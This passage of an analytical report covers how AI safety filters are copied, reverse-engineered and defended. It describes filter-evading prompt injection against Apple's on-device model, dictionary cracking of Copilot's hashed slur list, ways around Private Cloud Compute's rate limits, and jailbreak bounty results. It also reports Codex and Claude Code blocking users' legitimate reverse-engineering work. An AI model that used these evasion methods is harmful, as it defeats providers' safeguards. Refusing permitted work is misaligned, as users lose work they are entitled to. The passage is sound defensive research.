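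*ADS-C* (2026) presents a defence for businesses that sell a classifier's scores and so can't hide them. It builds on evidence that much of what makes the scores useful to a copier is in the categories the classifier did not choose, since these show which categories it treats as similar. The paper also explains why two other common defences are incomplete. Systems that look for unusual queries are less effective when an attacker's queries look ordinary, and a watermark may help prove afterwards that someone copied a model but doesn't prevent the copying.

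Providers of chat models can alter answers slightly to make them less useful for training a copy. Liu and colleagues found that how well this works depends on how the attacker trains the copy. One such defence hindered a method that generates its own follow-up questions but had little effect on two others, while another defence had a modest but more consistent effect. Providers have even less room to do this with a filter. If it outputs only "allow" or "block", they can mislead a copier only by returning some wrong decisions, which honest users would also receive.

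Limiting the number of queries also has uncertain effects. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 100 to 10,000, two of the four methods they tested produced copies that did worse on the knowledge and reasoning tests, and two produced copies whose answers became much less like the original's. This result may not apply to filters, because a simple allow-or-block classifier normally improves with more well-chosen examples. A limit would therefore probably hinder someone copying a filter more than someone copying a language model.

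Yao and colleagues suggest filters that change over time, so that a surrogate goes out of date. They did not test the idea, but a simple calculation indicates what it could achieve. Suppose a copy agrees with the original on a share $A$ of messages, and an update reverses the original's decision on a share $c$ of them, regardless of whether the copy was right. The new agreement is

$$A' = A(1-c) + (1-A)c.$$

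If a copy agrees with the original filter on 95% of messages and an update reverses 2% of the filter's decisions, agreement falls to about 93%. Agreement on borderline messages falls further if all the reversals are near the boundary. In the invented example, 2% of 1,000 messages is 20, a quarter of the 80 borderline messages. A better copy that had agreed with the original on 90% of those 80 would now agree on 70%.

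If the provider changes its filter, an attacker can copy the new one by querying the service again. If a new copy costs less than $85, the provider would have to change the filter often to make much difference, and it would have to test each version in case it lets through something the old one caught. Users would find that the same question worked one week and failed the next. The provider can also reverse only so many decisions to be unpredictable, because if the old decisions were the best it could make, the new ones are worse.

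Filters do change for better reasons, and those changes also make copies less accurate. After Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, a surrogate trained on the June version would still have predicted a switch to another model for many questions that Fable 5 now answered.

Providers can also use outside models of a filter. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner and Akpinar (2026) of Microsoft trained models to predict whether a filter's decision on a message was correct, using only labelled examples and the filter's visible decisions. They designed the method for services where privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages. They tested it on 13 collections of safety and security data, holding back one collection each time to see whether the predictions worked on unfamiliar material. The models could expose systematic failures and identify decisions that should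 not be left to the filter alone. A surrogate filter trained to agree with the original would repeat such failures without marking them as mistakes, so *CorrectGuard* needs examples with known correct answers.

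## What obfuscation, encryption and locked devices prevent

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an enemy should be able to steal a cipher system "without causing trouble", as Bellovin and Bush (2002) translate him in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. In a comment quoted in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Steve Bellovin adds that designers should assume their opponents have a copy of the system, though they don't have to publish everything. A company that puts a safety filter in a phone or an app has to assume this, because it gives every user a copy of the filter.

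The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder similarly advised that software protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design (quoted in Shostack + Friends, 2005). A good key is short and random, and its owner can replace it in seconds if someone steals it.

A safety filter has no part that works like an encryption key. Its word list, weights and blocking threshold may be secret, but they are the mechanism itself. The weights come closest to a key, since nobody could guess them. But a provider can't pick new weights at random, the way it can pick a new key, and a retrained filter may repeat some of the old one's mistakes. An attacker can also find mistakes without the weights, because every query returns a decision. Chatbots use real keys for other purposes, such as proving that a user has logged in. Those keys control who can send a request, but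 they don't affect whether the filter judges it correctly.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The best argument for secrecy is that most attackers have limited skill and patience. CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, published a defence of "security through obscurity", arguing that it works in many cases. The piece also argues that people who publish flaws to force a fix often harm the public. But it warns makers against relying mainly on secrecy, which will not hold for long against determined opponents.

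A simple calculation shows what a delay is worth. If a maker changes its hidden rules every $U$ days and an attacker needs $D$ days to extract each version, the attacker has the current rules for a share

$$\frac{U-D}{U}$$

of the time. With monthly changes and three days' work, that is 90%. A protection that stretches the work to 15 days cuts it to 50%, and a tool that shortens it to one day raises it to 97%. Because the first person to succeed can share the result, $D$ depends on the fastest capable attacker.

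The argument against secrecy is that it also keeps out people who would report flaws. Researchers with an employer and a reputation to protect are more likely than attackers to respect a licence that forbids taking the software apart. Secrecy lets even harmless errors last longer. For instance, the misspelled name in Apple's rule files became known only after someone decrypted them.

Keeping a filter secret is worthwhile if doing so takes little effort and the filter would still be useful after a leak, but secrecy is a poor reason to leave a known weakness unfixed.

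### Protecting code and files

Obfuscation changes a program so that it works as before but is harder to understand. The simplest kind removes or replaces the names programmers gave to parts of the code. A function called "check_banned_words" becomes "a7", so an investigator can no longer find the filter by searching for a likely name.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such measures hinder AI models. It introduces SRE-Bench, the benchmark on which OpenAI tested Astra. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could recognise them from its training, and compiled them into 262 files with six tasks each. Removing the names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% and those of three stronger models by 10% to 15%, but did not lower Astra's score.

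Encryption protects a program's files only in storage, as Apple's rule files showed. A carefully designed program decrypts only a small piece into memory at a time and erases it after use, so an investigator has to collect the pieces while the program runs.

Investigators often use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its memory. Some programs check for signs of a debugger and shut down or misbehave if they find any. An investigator can remove that check, so the program may also verify that nobody has altered its code. Each check adds work, but the investigator controls the computer the program runs on and can remove the second check too.

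Spence and colleagues wrote 44 protections of these and related kinds and applied them to some of the files. The table gives average scores out of 6 for protected and unprotected files compiled with the same settings.

| Model | Without protection | With protection | Cost per point, compared with unprotected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | At least 9 times |
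| GPT-6 Astra | | 0.10 lower | 1.5 times |

The protections did little to hinder Astra beyond raising the price of an analysis by half. They almost completely stopped Fable 5.1, which was nearly as good as Astra on the unprotected files. These results may not apply exactly to chatbot clients, because the protected files were Linux programs and the benchmark's programs averaged about 17,000 lines of code, far fewer than the 512,000 lines in the Claude Code leak.

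### Protecting the device

Many phones and computers can store keys in a protected area of hardware. An app can use the hardware to decrypt or sign something, but cannot read the key. This stops an attacker from copying the key to another machine, even with full control of the ordinary software. But if the hardware decrypts a word list and passes it to an app, the list is in ordinary memory, where that attacker can read it. Motivated attackers who have the device in hand also have ways to extract design secrets from its chips, according to All About Circuits.

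Attestation uses such a key to prove to a server that a client is unmodified. The server sends a random number $n$. For a request $r$, the device returns

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(n, h(r)\big),$$

where $k$ is the key locked in the hardware and $h(r)$ is a short fingerprint of the request. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature, and the fingerprint ties the signature to one request. The device's maker vouches that $k$ belongs to a genuine device running the genuine app, and the server verifies the signature.

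Attestation can stop a script that pretends to be the app, or an edited app that skips a local check. It doesn't stop someone from typing a harmful request into the genuine app, because that request also gets a valid signature. Attackers can also get around attestation by automating real phones or exploiting a flaw in the operating system. It may lock out honest users with old or customised devices. Ordinary web browsers generally can't provide attestation, so a chatbot that also has a website must either accept clients it cannot verify or turn those visitors away.

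### Guessing the words on a hidden list

A maker can store a filter's word list on the device as hashes, so that anyone who opens the file sees only numbers. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and with a good one there is no practical way to recover the text from the number. The filter hashes each word in a message and checks whether the result is in its list.

The investigator can still hash every word in a dictionary and look for matches. At a million guesses a second, a million words take one second. Hashing protects a long random password because no dictionary contains it, but a list of banned words is useful only if it contains words that people write.

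A deliberately slow hash helps less than one might expect. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, a million guesses take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. But the filter must run the same function. To check every word, pair of words and group of three in a 200-word message, it would need

$$200 + 199 + 198 = 597$$

hashes, which would take about a minute. The maker's users would wait that long for every message, whereas the investigator has to go through the dictionary only once and can divide the work among many computers.

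In August 2021, Dolan-Gavitt adapted a password-guessing program to crack the hashed list of slurs in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot (*JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*). Copilot's hashes were 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so different texts could share one. The roughly 209 billion possible strings of eight lower-case letters would give about 49 matches for each hash, nearly all of them nonsense. A dictionary of a million words, however, has about one chance in 4,300 of matching a given hash by accident. A match with a real word is therefore probably correct, particularly if the word is a slur.

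### Why no method can hide every program

The dictionary attack only requires the investigator to run the filter, so it would work just as well if nobody could read the filter's code. A perfect obfuscator would make running a program the only way to learn about it. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) gives the full proof.

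They require three things of an obfuscator $O$. The new program $O(P)$ must compute the same results as the original $P$. It must not be enormously longer or slower. And it must be a "virtual black box", which means that for every efficient analyst $A$ who reads $O(P)$, there is an efficient analyst $S$ who can only run $P$ and does almost equally well:

$$\big|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P} = 1]\big| \le \alpha(|P|).$$

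Here each analyst answers a yes-or-no question about $P$, with 1 for yes. $S$ also receives the program's length $|P|$, and $\alpha$ is an error that becomes negligible as the length grows.

The counterexample is a program that can examine its own code. Choose two secret strings $a$ and $b$, each $k$ bits long, and write a program with two modes:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } x = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad D(Q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q(a) = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

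In the first mode, the program returns $b$ if the user enters $a$. In the second, it takes another program $Q$ as input, runs $Q$ on $a$, and returns whether the result is $b$.

Someone who has the code can extract the part that performs $C$ and feed it to $D$. $D$ then always outputs 1, however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled the code, because the scrambled version must still do what the original does. Someone who can only send inputs has to guess $a$. With $k = 128$, each guess has about one chance in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ of being right, so in practice this person sees only zeros.

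If the first mode is replaced with one that always returns 0, a person with the code can detect the change because $D$ now returns 0, while a person without the code sees zeros as before and cannot tell the two programs apart. The code therefore reveals a fact that cannot be learned from the program's behaviour, which breaks the third requirement. The proof needs an extra construction for programs that accept inputs of only one fixed size, because the obfuscated code may be too long to feed back in.

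Barak and colleagues also proved the stronger result that, for some programs, anyone with a working version, however disguised, can reconstruct the original source code, while someone who can run the program but not see its code learns almost nothing.

The theorem refutes any claim that a product can turn every program into a virtual black box, but it doesn't imply that every program is readable. The researchers call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and an ordinary word filter doesn't examine its own code. Cryptographers have found ways to hide some very simple programs, such as one that accepts a single secret password. Weaker kinds of obfuscation can still slow people down.

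Even a virtual black box would be a weak defence for a filter on a user's device, because the owner could still test the filter without limit, as Agyemang and colleagues did with Apple's small models.

Barak and colleagues proposed a more modest goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same results, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them a piece of obfuscated code came from. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this by replacing every program with the first one in alphabetical order that has the same length and behaviour, so that both programs turn into the same code.

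This guarantee hides how the programmer wrote the program, but it doesn't ensure that any particular fact about the program stays hidden. If every short program with a filter's behaviour must contain the banned words in readable form, the obfuscated version may contain them too. However, Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind would hide essentially as much as any other method could, if it first pads the program to the length of that method's output.

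For years nobody knew how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator on assumptions that cryptographers trusted. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build one on four such assumptions. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the result but noted that simple calculations would take several days.

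Obfuscation methods meant to resist quantum computers are less settled. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the candidates based on lattices, a branch of mathematics used in newer encryption, all rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have broken. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes one bottleneck, but another step still takes up most of the computation. PSE, a group working on a practical version, has a plan called *Machina iO* that sets a 2026 target of at least 64 bits and lists the project as 10% complete. Since 64 bits is only about eight characters of text, a filter that reads whole chat messages is still far from feasible.

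### Apple's sealed model

Apple's on-device language model is a good test of how much a locked design can protect. Apps cannot load the model directly. They send a request to the operating system, which runs an input filter, the model and an output filter as a single operation. If either filter rejects the text, the app gets an error. *Rotten Apples*, by researchers at RSAC, the company that runs the security conference of the same name, reports that the researchers knew of no way to reach the model without passing through both filters, or to read its weights in usable form.

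The researchers imagined an attacker who doesn't own the device but controls a web page or email that an app passes to the model. The attacker wants the model to ignore the app's task and show the user something offensive or deceptive. The researchers planted an instruction that the model tends to follow, and disguised the forbidden text so that the filters missed it but the screen displayed it normally.

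For each test, the team randomly chose an ordinary task for the app, an offensive phrase for the model to produce and a Wikipedia paragraph to surround the attack. The attack worked in 76 of 100 tests, so the underlying rate is probably between about 68% and 84%. The tests measured whether the model would display a chosen phrase, so they don't show how often it would supply dangerous knowledge that the attacker lacked. The possible harm depends on what an app lets the model read and do. The team estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people had installed apps that might be vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*. The team had seen no malicious use.

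Apple's design prevented apps from skipping the filters the way a user can skip a check in an ordinary client. But sealing the filters did not improve their ability to recognise unsafe text, and a weakness there was enough to get past them. Locking the device against its owner did not help either, because this attacker only needed to get text to the model.

RSAC notified Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections 160 days later, on 24 March 2026, in new versions of its phone and computer software. Users were protected only once they had installed the update. Any filter on a device has this disadvantage, since a provider can change a filter on its own servers for everyone at once.

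### AI makes compiled programs cheaper to read

Obfuscation has always depended on skilled labour being expensive. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, compared nine AI models with people who had analysed the same two small compiled programs in an earlier study. They scored each written analysis on seven points of understanding. Of the earlier study's 48 participants, they used the ten with the best ratio of score to time on each program.

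| | First program: score | First program: minutes | Second program: score | Second program: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 75.0 | 5.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 11.1 |

The times for the models are averages over all three. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware, though it needs a lot of hardware.

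The other six models were much less reliable. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored nothing, an open-weight model had barely looked at the program and still wrote a full report with invented findings. Someone who uses a weak model to study a chatbot's client may therefore get a convincing description of a filter that doesn't exist. Strong models also make mistakes. Even without safeguards or a budget limit, Astra failed to complete all six tasks in 12% of its SRE-Bench attempts, and a person studying a real app has no grader to identify those attempts.

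Program size is another limit. The best models in Doria and colleagues' study read widely through the program and rarely went back, which works only while the code fits in the model's memory. The researchers measured 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group, were too large for a model that can hold a million tokens.

In autumn 2026 hobbyists gained these abilities. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes people using AI to recover the source code of old software, including Photoshop, bank mainframe programs, and games such as GoldenEye and Halo. AI suits this work because a program can check whether each reconstructed piece matches the original and return the result to the model. An investigator can check a reconstructed chatbot client in the same way, but cannot do this for a filter on a server because they have no copy of the original to compare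 with.

A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything connected these methods to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. People used it to study the software in smart televisions and how 3D printers communicate, and to revive devices their manufacturers had abandoned.

The law has also relied on reverse engineering being hard. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difficulty used to separate permitted study from forbidden copying, because few people would do the work just to make a copy. It concludes that difficulty no longer separates the two now that AI does much of the work.

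### Limits on AI-assisted reverse engineering

AI companies can restrict the use of their tools for reverse engineering, even when software makers can't protect their programs from it. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) dates the first reports of bans from Codex to 12 October 2026. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that by November Claude Code was refusing to decompile programs for several users. Some Codex users had received warnings or restrictions, and one who had worked on Samsung televisions had lost an account for "cyber abuse".

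Anthropic used two measures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* quotes an employee who confirmed that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt to steer Opus 5.5 away from recreating other people's games. The employee gave copyright as the reason. The wider blocks apparently came from cybersecurity classifiers. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) explains that when one of these flags a request to Opus 5.5 or a Fable model, Claude Code runs it on the older Opus 4.8 and stays with that model until the user switches back. Neither company had officially banned reverse engineering.

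OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called the company's blocks "mostly accidental" and blamed "difficult decision boundaries". He said Codex users were free to reverse engineer software and OpenAI was fixing the problem. Koebler sees the restrictions as large companies protecting one another from their customers. That may fit the rule about games, but Gogineni's explanation is more plausible for the rest. Reading a compiled program involves the same steps whether the user owns the television or wants to attack it, so a classifier given only the steps will confuse owners with attackers.

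In SRE-Bench, the provider's filter was a bigger obstacle for an ordinary user of Astra than the protections in the code. With its public safeguards on, Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 files, which Spence and colleagues attribute to frequent refusals on safety grounds. It produced none for the 64 game files, although the task was to find hidden features in a game written for the benchmark.

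Koebler reports that people who do this work are moving to models they can use without the risk of having their accounts disabled. VPNLab.io describes the same move to local open-weight models among researchers who check what devices send to their manufacturers. Providers cannot see what these users study on local models, so the restrictions also reduce AI companies' ability to notice misuse.

How much an attacker loses by switching models depends on the target. On small programs without special protection, Kimi K3 did as well as the best closed models that Doria and colleagues tested. Spence and colleagues did not test Kimi K3 on protected programs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a company that releases its models' weights, averaged only 0.85 out of 6 across the benchmark, and protection reduced every model except Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.33 or less. Obfuscation combined with account restrictions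 may therefore stop many people who would have succeeded with Astra's help. That advantage could be brief, because the average score of OpenAI's models rose from 1.02 for GPT-5.5 to 3.69 for Sol and 5.55 for Astra on the files that produced a gradable result.

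## What server-side enforcement prevents and what it leaves open

Obfuscation and locked hardware make a check on the user's device harder to read or remove. With server-side enforcement, the provider instead makes and applies the safety decision on its own computers, whatever the client does.

The principle that a server must not trust a check made only by the client is older than chatbots. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that "relies on the client to implement a mechanism" meant to protect the server. In its example, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change a customer's address. The client sends an address change only after a successful login, so the programmer assumes that anyone who sends one has logged in. An attacker can edit the client to skip the login and send the change directly. The remedy is to repeat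 every client check on the server.

The client's copy of a check is still useful because it alerts honest users to their mistakes immediately. It also helps the server detect intruders, since a message the genuine client would have rejected probably came from a modified one.

Developers still leave security checks to the client. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 285 vulnerabilities of this type. MITRE cites a 2022 study of industrial control products from ten manufacturers, several of which left the login check to the client. Eurostar's chatbot had a related flaw because its server relied on the client's copy of earlier messages.

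Moving a filter to the provider's server stops users from removing it, as long as every route to the model passes through the filter. It also hides the filter's word list, weights and threshold, although timing leaks and surrogate filters can reveal some of what they do. Moving the filter doesn't make it more accurate, so users can still send messages until one gets through, but the provider can now count, record and refuse each attempt.

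### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices handle some AI requests with a model on the device and send others to Private Cloud Compute, a system that runs a larger model on Apple's servers. For example, proofreading a text happens on the device, while summarising an email uses the server. The software does not tell the user which it has chosen. Apple promises that the system doesn't store requests and can't link them to a user's account. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the client software to check whether the system worked as Apple had documented.

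Apple issues each eligible device a long-lived credential. The device exchanges this for batches of one-time passes and attaches one pass to each request. (Apple calls both tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads.) Apple signs them with a cryptographic method that lets a server confirm a signature without recognising which device received it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address.

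Apple offers no general chat window for the server model, only features such as summaries and suggested replies. Dittmar and colleagues worked on a Mac with its built-in protections switched off and on an iPhone made for security research. They analysed the client to learn how Apple's own features send requests, then used that knowledge to build a general chat interface. The device's operating system enforced the rule about which apps could use the model, so the rule failed once the researchers controlled the operating system. The server answered their open-ended questions, which let them run standard knowledge tests on a model that only Apple had tested before. The model was less accurate than most competitors.

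The chat interface removed a restriction on the product but did not remove a safety filter. The researchers report that Apple filters content much as other providers do, and they considered the potential for abuse small.

The server's limits on use were much harder to get around. After about 1,000 requests, a credential stopped working until the next day, and changing the client couldn't prevent this. As few as 400 consecutive requests in a day were enough to trigger a separate limit that disabled the credential for one to two months. However, both limits applied to each credential rather than to each person. One device could obtain six credentials before Apple refused to issue more, and the team completed its tests with credentials from several devices in its lab.

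Apple's privacy design helps explain this weakness. Because its servers can't identify who sent a request, they can't count one person's requests or monitor accounts as OpenAI does. Apple can limit what it issues to each device, but it has given up part of a safety layer for privacy.

Dittmar and colleagues also compared the server's behaviour with Apple's documentation and published source code. The server was supposed to verify that a one-time pass came from the credential sent with it, but it accepted passes from a different device. It also accepted the same pass between two and five times and did not check the signature on the long-lived credential, although the published code contains that check. It did reject expired passes and blank credentials.

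These gaps were minor when the researchers found them, because every request still needed a genuine pass. Strict single use is also hard to achieve, since the server must keep a record of every used pass until it expires. The unchecked signature could matter more later. Apple includes the credential in each request so that it can act against future abuse, and an attacker might be able to evade a measure that relied on it. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but it did not change the checks. Reading the published code would not have revealed these gaps, because it contains a check that the live server was not making.

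### How many attempts an attacker gets

The clearest benefit of moving a filter to a server is that the attacker gets far fewer tests. Suppose a program can test an on-device filter 100 times a second. In a day it can make

$$100 \times 86{,}400 = 8{,}640{,}000$$

tests, compared with about 1,000 requests for one Private Cloud Compute credential. If a search needs $N$ tests, and the attacker has $m$ credentials that each allow $r$ requests a day, it takes

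$$t = \frac{N}{mr}$$

days. A search that takes one day on the device would take 8,640 days, or more than 23 years, with one credential. With six it would take almost four years, and lockouts of a month or two would make it longer still.

The formula also shows where the protection is weak. An attacker who can open accounts cheaply increases $m$. A provider with business customers can't set $r$ very low, because some of them send thousands of legitimate requests a day. And $N$ is only one request for an attacker who has already found a working jailbreak, perhaps by testing a surrogate filter or reading a forum.

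### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

How many tests an attacker needs depends on how well the filter judges messages. Anthropic has published detailed measurements of how well its own filters do this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the input and output classifiers that the exchange classifier later replaced. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about allowed and forbidden content. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers from these rules. Anthropic has the examples translated, reworded and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the results. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

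To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unrestricted model. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions.

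The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The result is also harder to interpret because the best attackers mostly exploited the scoring. Some replaced the questions with milder ones, and others earned points by producing very long answers. Many high-scoring answers were therefore less dangerous than their scores suggest.

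One report did seem to answer all ten questions, but it had benefited from a bug in the surrounding software. The server could send up to 128 more tokens even after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. A provider therefore has to test the whole service as well as the filter.

The researchers also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the participants' messages. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one with trained refusals. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had changed the questions' meaning, but on these messages the classifiers reduced the success rate much more than the trained refusals did.

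A later version was practical enough to deploy. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also used 23.7% more computing power.

Human attackers then did better than the generated attacks had suggested. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Together, the participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the attempt.

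The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared the older pair of classifiers with the exchange classifier and two later designs that need less computation. The table gives their results. A serious hole is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

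| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious holes per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with linear probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the final version's live trial, the probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges (5.5%) to the second stage for a closer look, and the system flagged 50. The system used little computing power because so few exchanges reached the second stage. That saving is the best-supported result in the table.

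The evidence that the final version is also harder to defeat is thinner. Testers found one serious hole in about 198,000 attempts. At the older pair's rate they would have found 3.7, and the probability of finding one or none by luck would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The fall in refusals is smaller than it appears. They compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

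Paid testers found no universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A prize competition can therefore miss weaknesses that the most capable attackers would find.

Server-side enforcement can also limit the number of attempts. At 100 attempts a second, a program could test an on-device filter 198,000 times in 33 minutes. With one credential and a limit of 1,000 attempts a day, it would need more than six months. Automated attempts are cruder than those of paid experts, but a program that can learn from each result benefits much more from the faster rate.

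A disguise that gets past a filter can still make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two ways of disguising requests and answers to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to use such disguises can therefore make the answers they get less useful. But the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

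### Filters in current services

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company changed a server-side filter after releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards would normally have kept it from discussing, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

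When the service resumed, everyone had the new filter without installing anything, unlike users of Apple's on-device filters. But Anthropic's quick repair also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

The jailbreak probably did not justify such a response. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that provides what other models already offer.

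The dispute also shows why outsiders can misread a filter. Anthropic later explained that it wanted to block Fable 5 only from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. As in biology, it also blocked some lower-risk requests as a safety margin. A cybersecurity request that gets through may therefore be one the company meant to allow, or a lower-risk one from that margin. Anthropic also does not try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt.

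Providers can adjust a margin as their classifiers improve. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, a wider margin than usual because the model was better at cybersecurity. Its safeguards still caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

Running a filter on a server doesn't guarantee that it works well. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models that their makers offer as online services. The nonprofit built a program that combined known jailbreak techniques, sent several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

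| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |

Users could not remove the server-side safeguards of any of these models, so the more than hundredfold difference must come from how well the safeguards classify requests. The estimates apply to a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's program. On some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The figures for the two strongest models are also estimates of how much more searching an attacker would need, not the price of a jailbreak someone has found.

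In adaptive testing, experts adjust their attacks to a system's responses. Such testing has found weaknesses in every system covered by the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Protection also varies by subject. In tests reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. A provider with strong filters for weapons may have much weaker ones for other subjects.

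Anthropic has also added a check that runs after the model answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server adds a short instruction asking Claude to identify the type of harm in the conversation, if any, and assign a priority for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

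That rate would be too high for a filter that blocks answers. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were harmful, the check would flag 78 of them along with 999 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be mistaken. It is more useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely. Anthropic says the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

### A proof about filters weaker than the model

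Most filters are much smaller and faster than the model they protect, because a provider can't afford to double the cost of every answer. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, there are harmful requests that no input filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent messages.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computation. Its maker chooses two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The solution is

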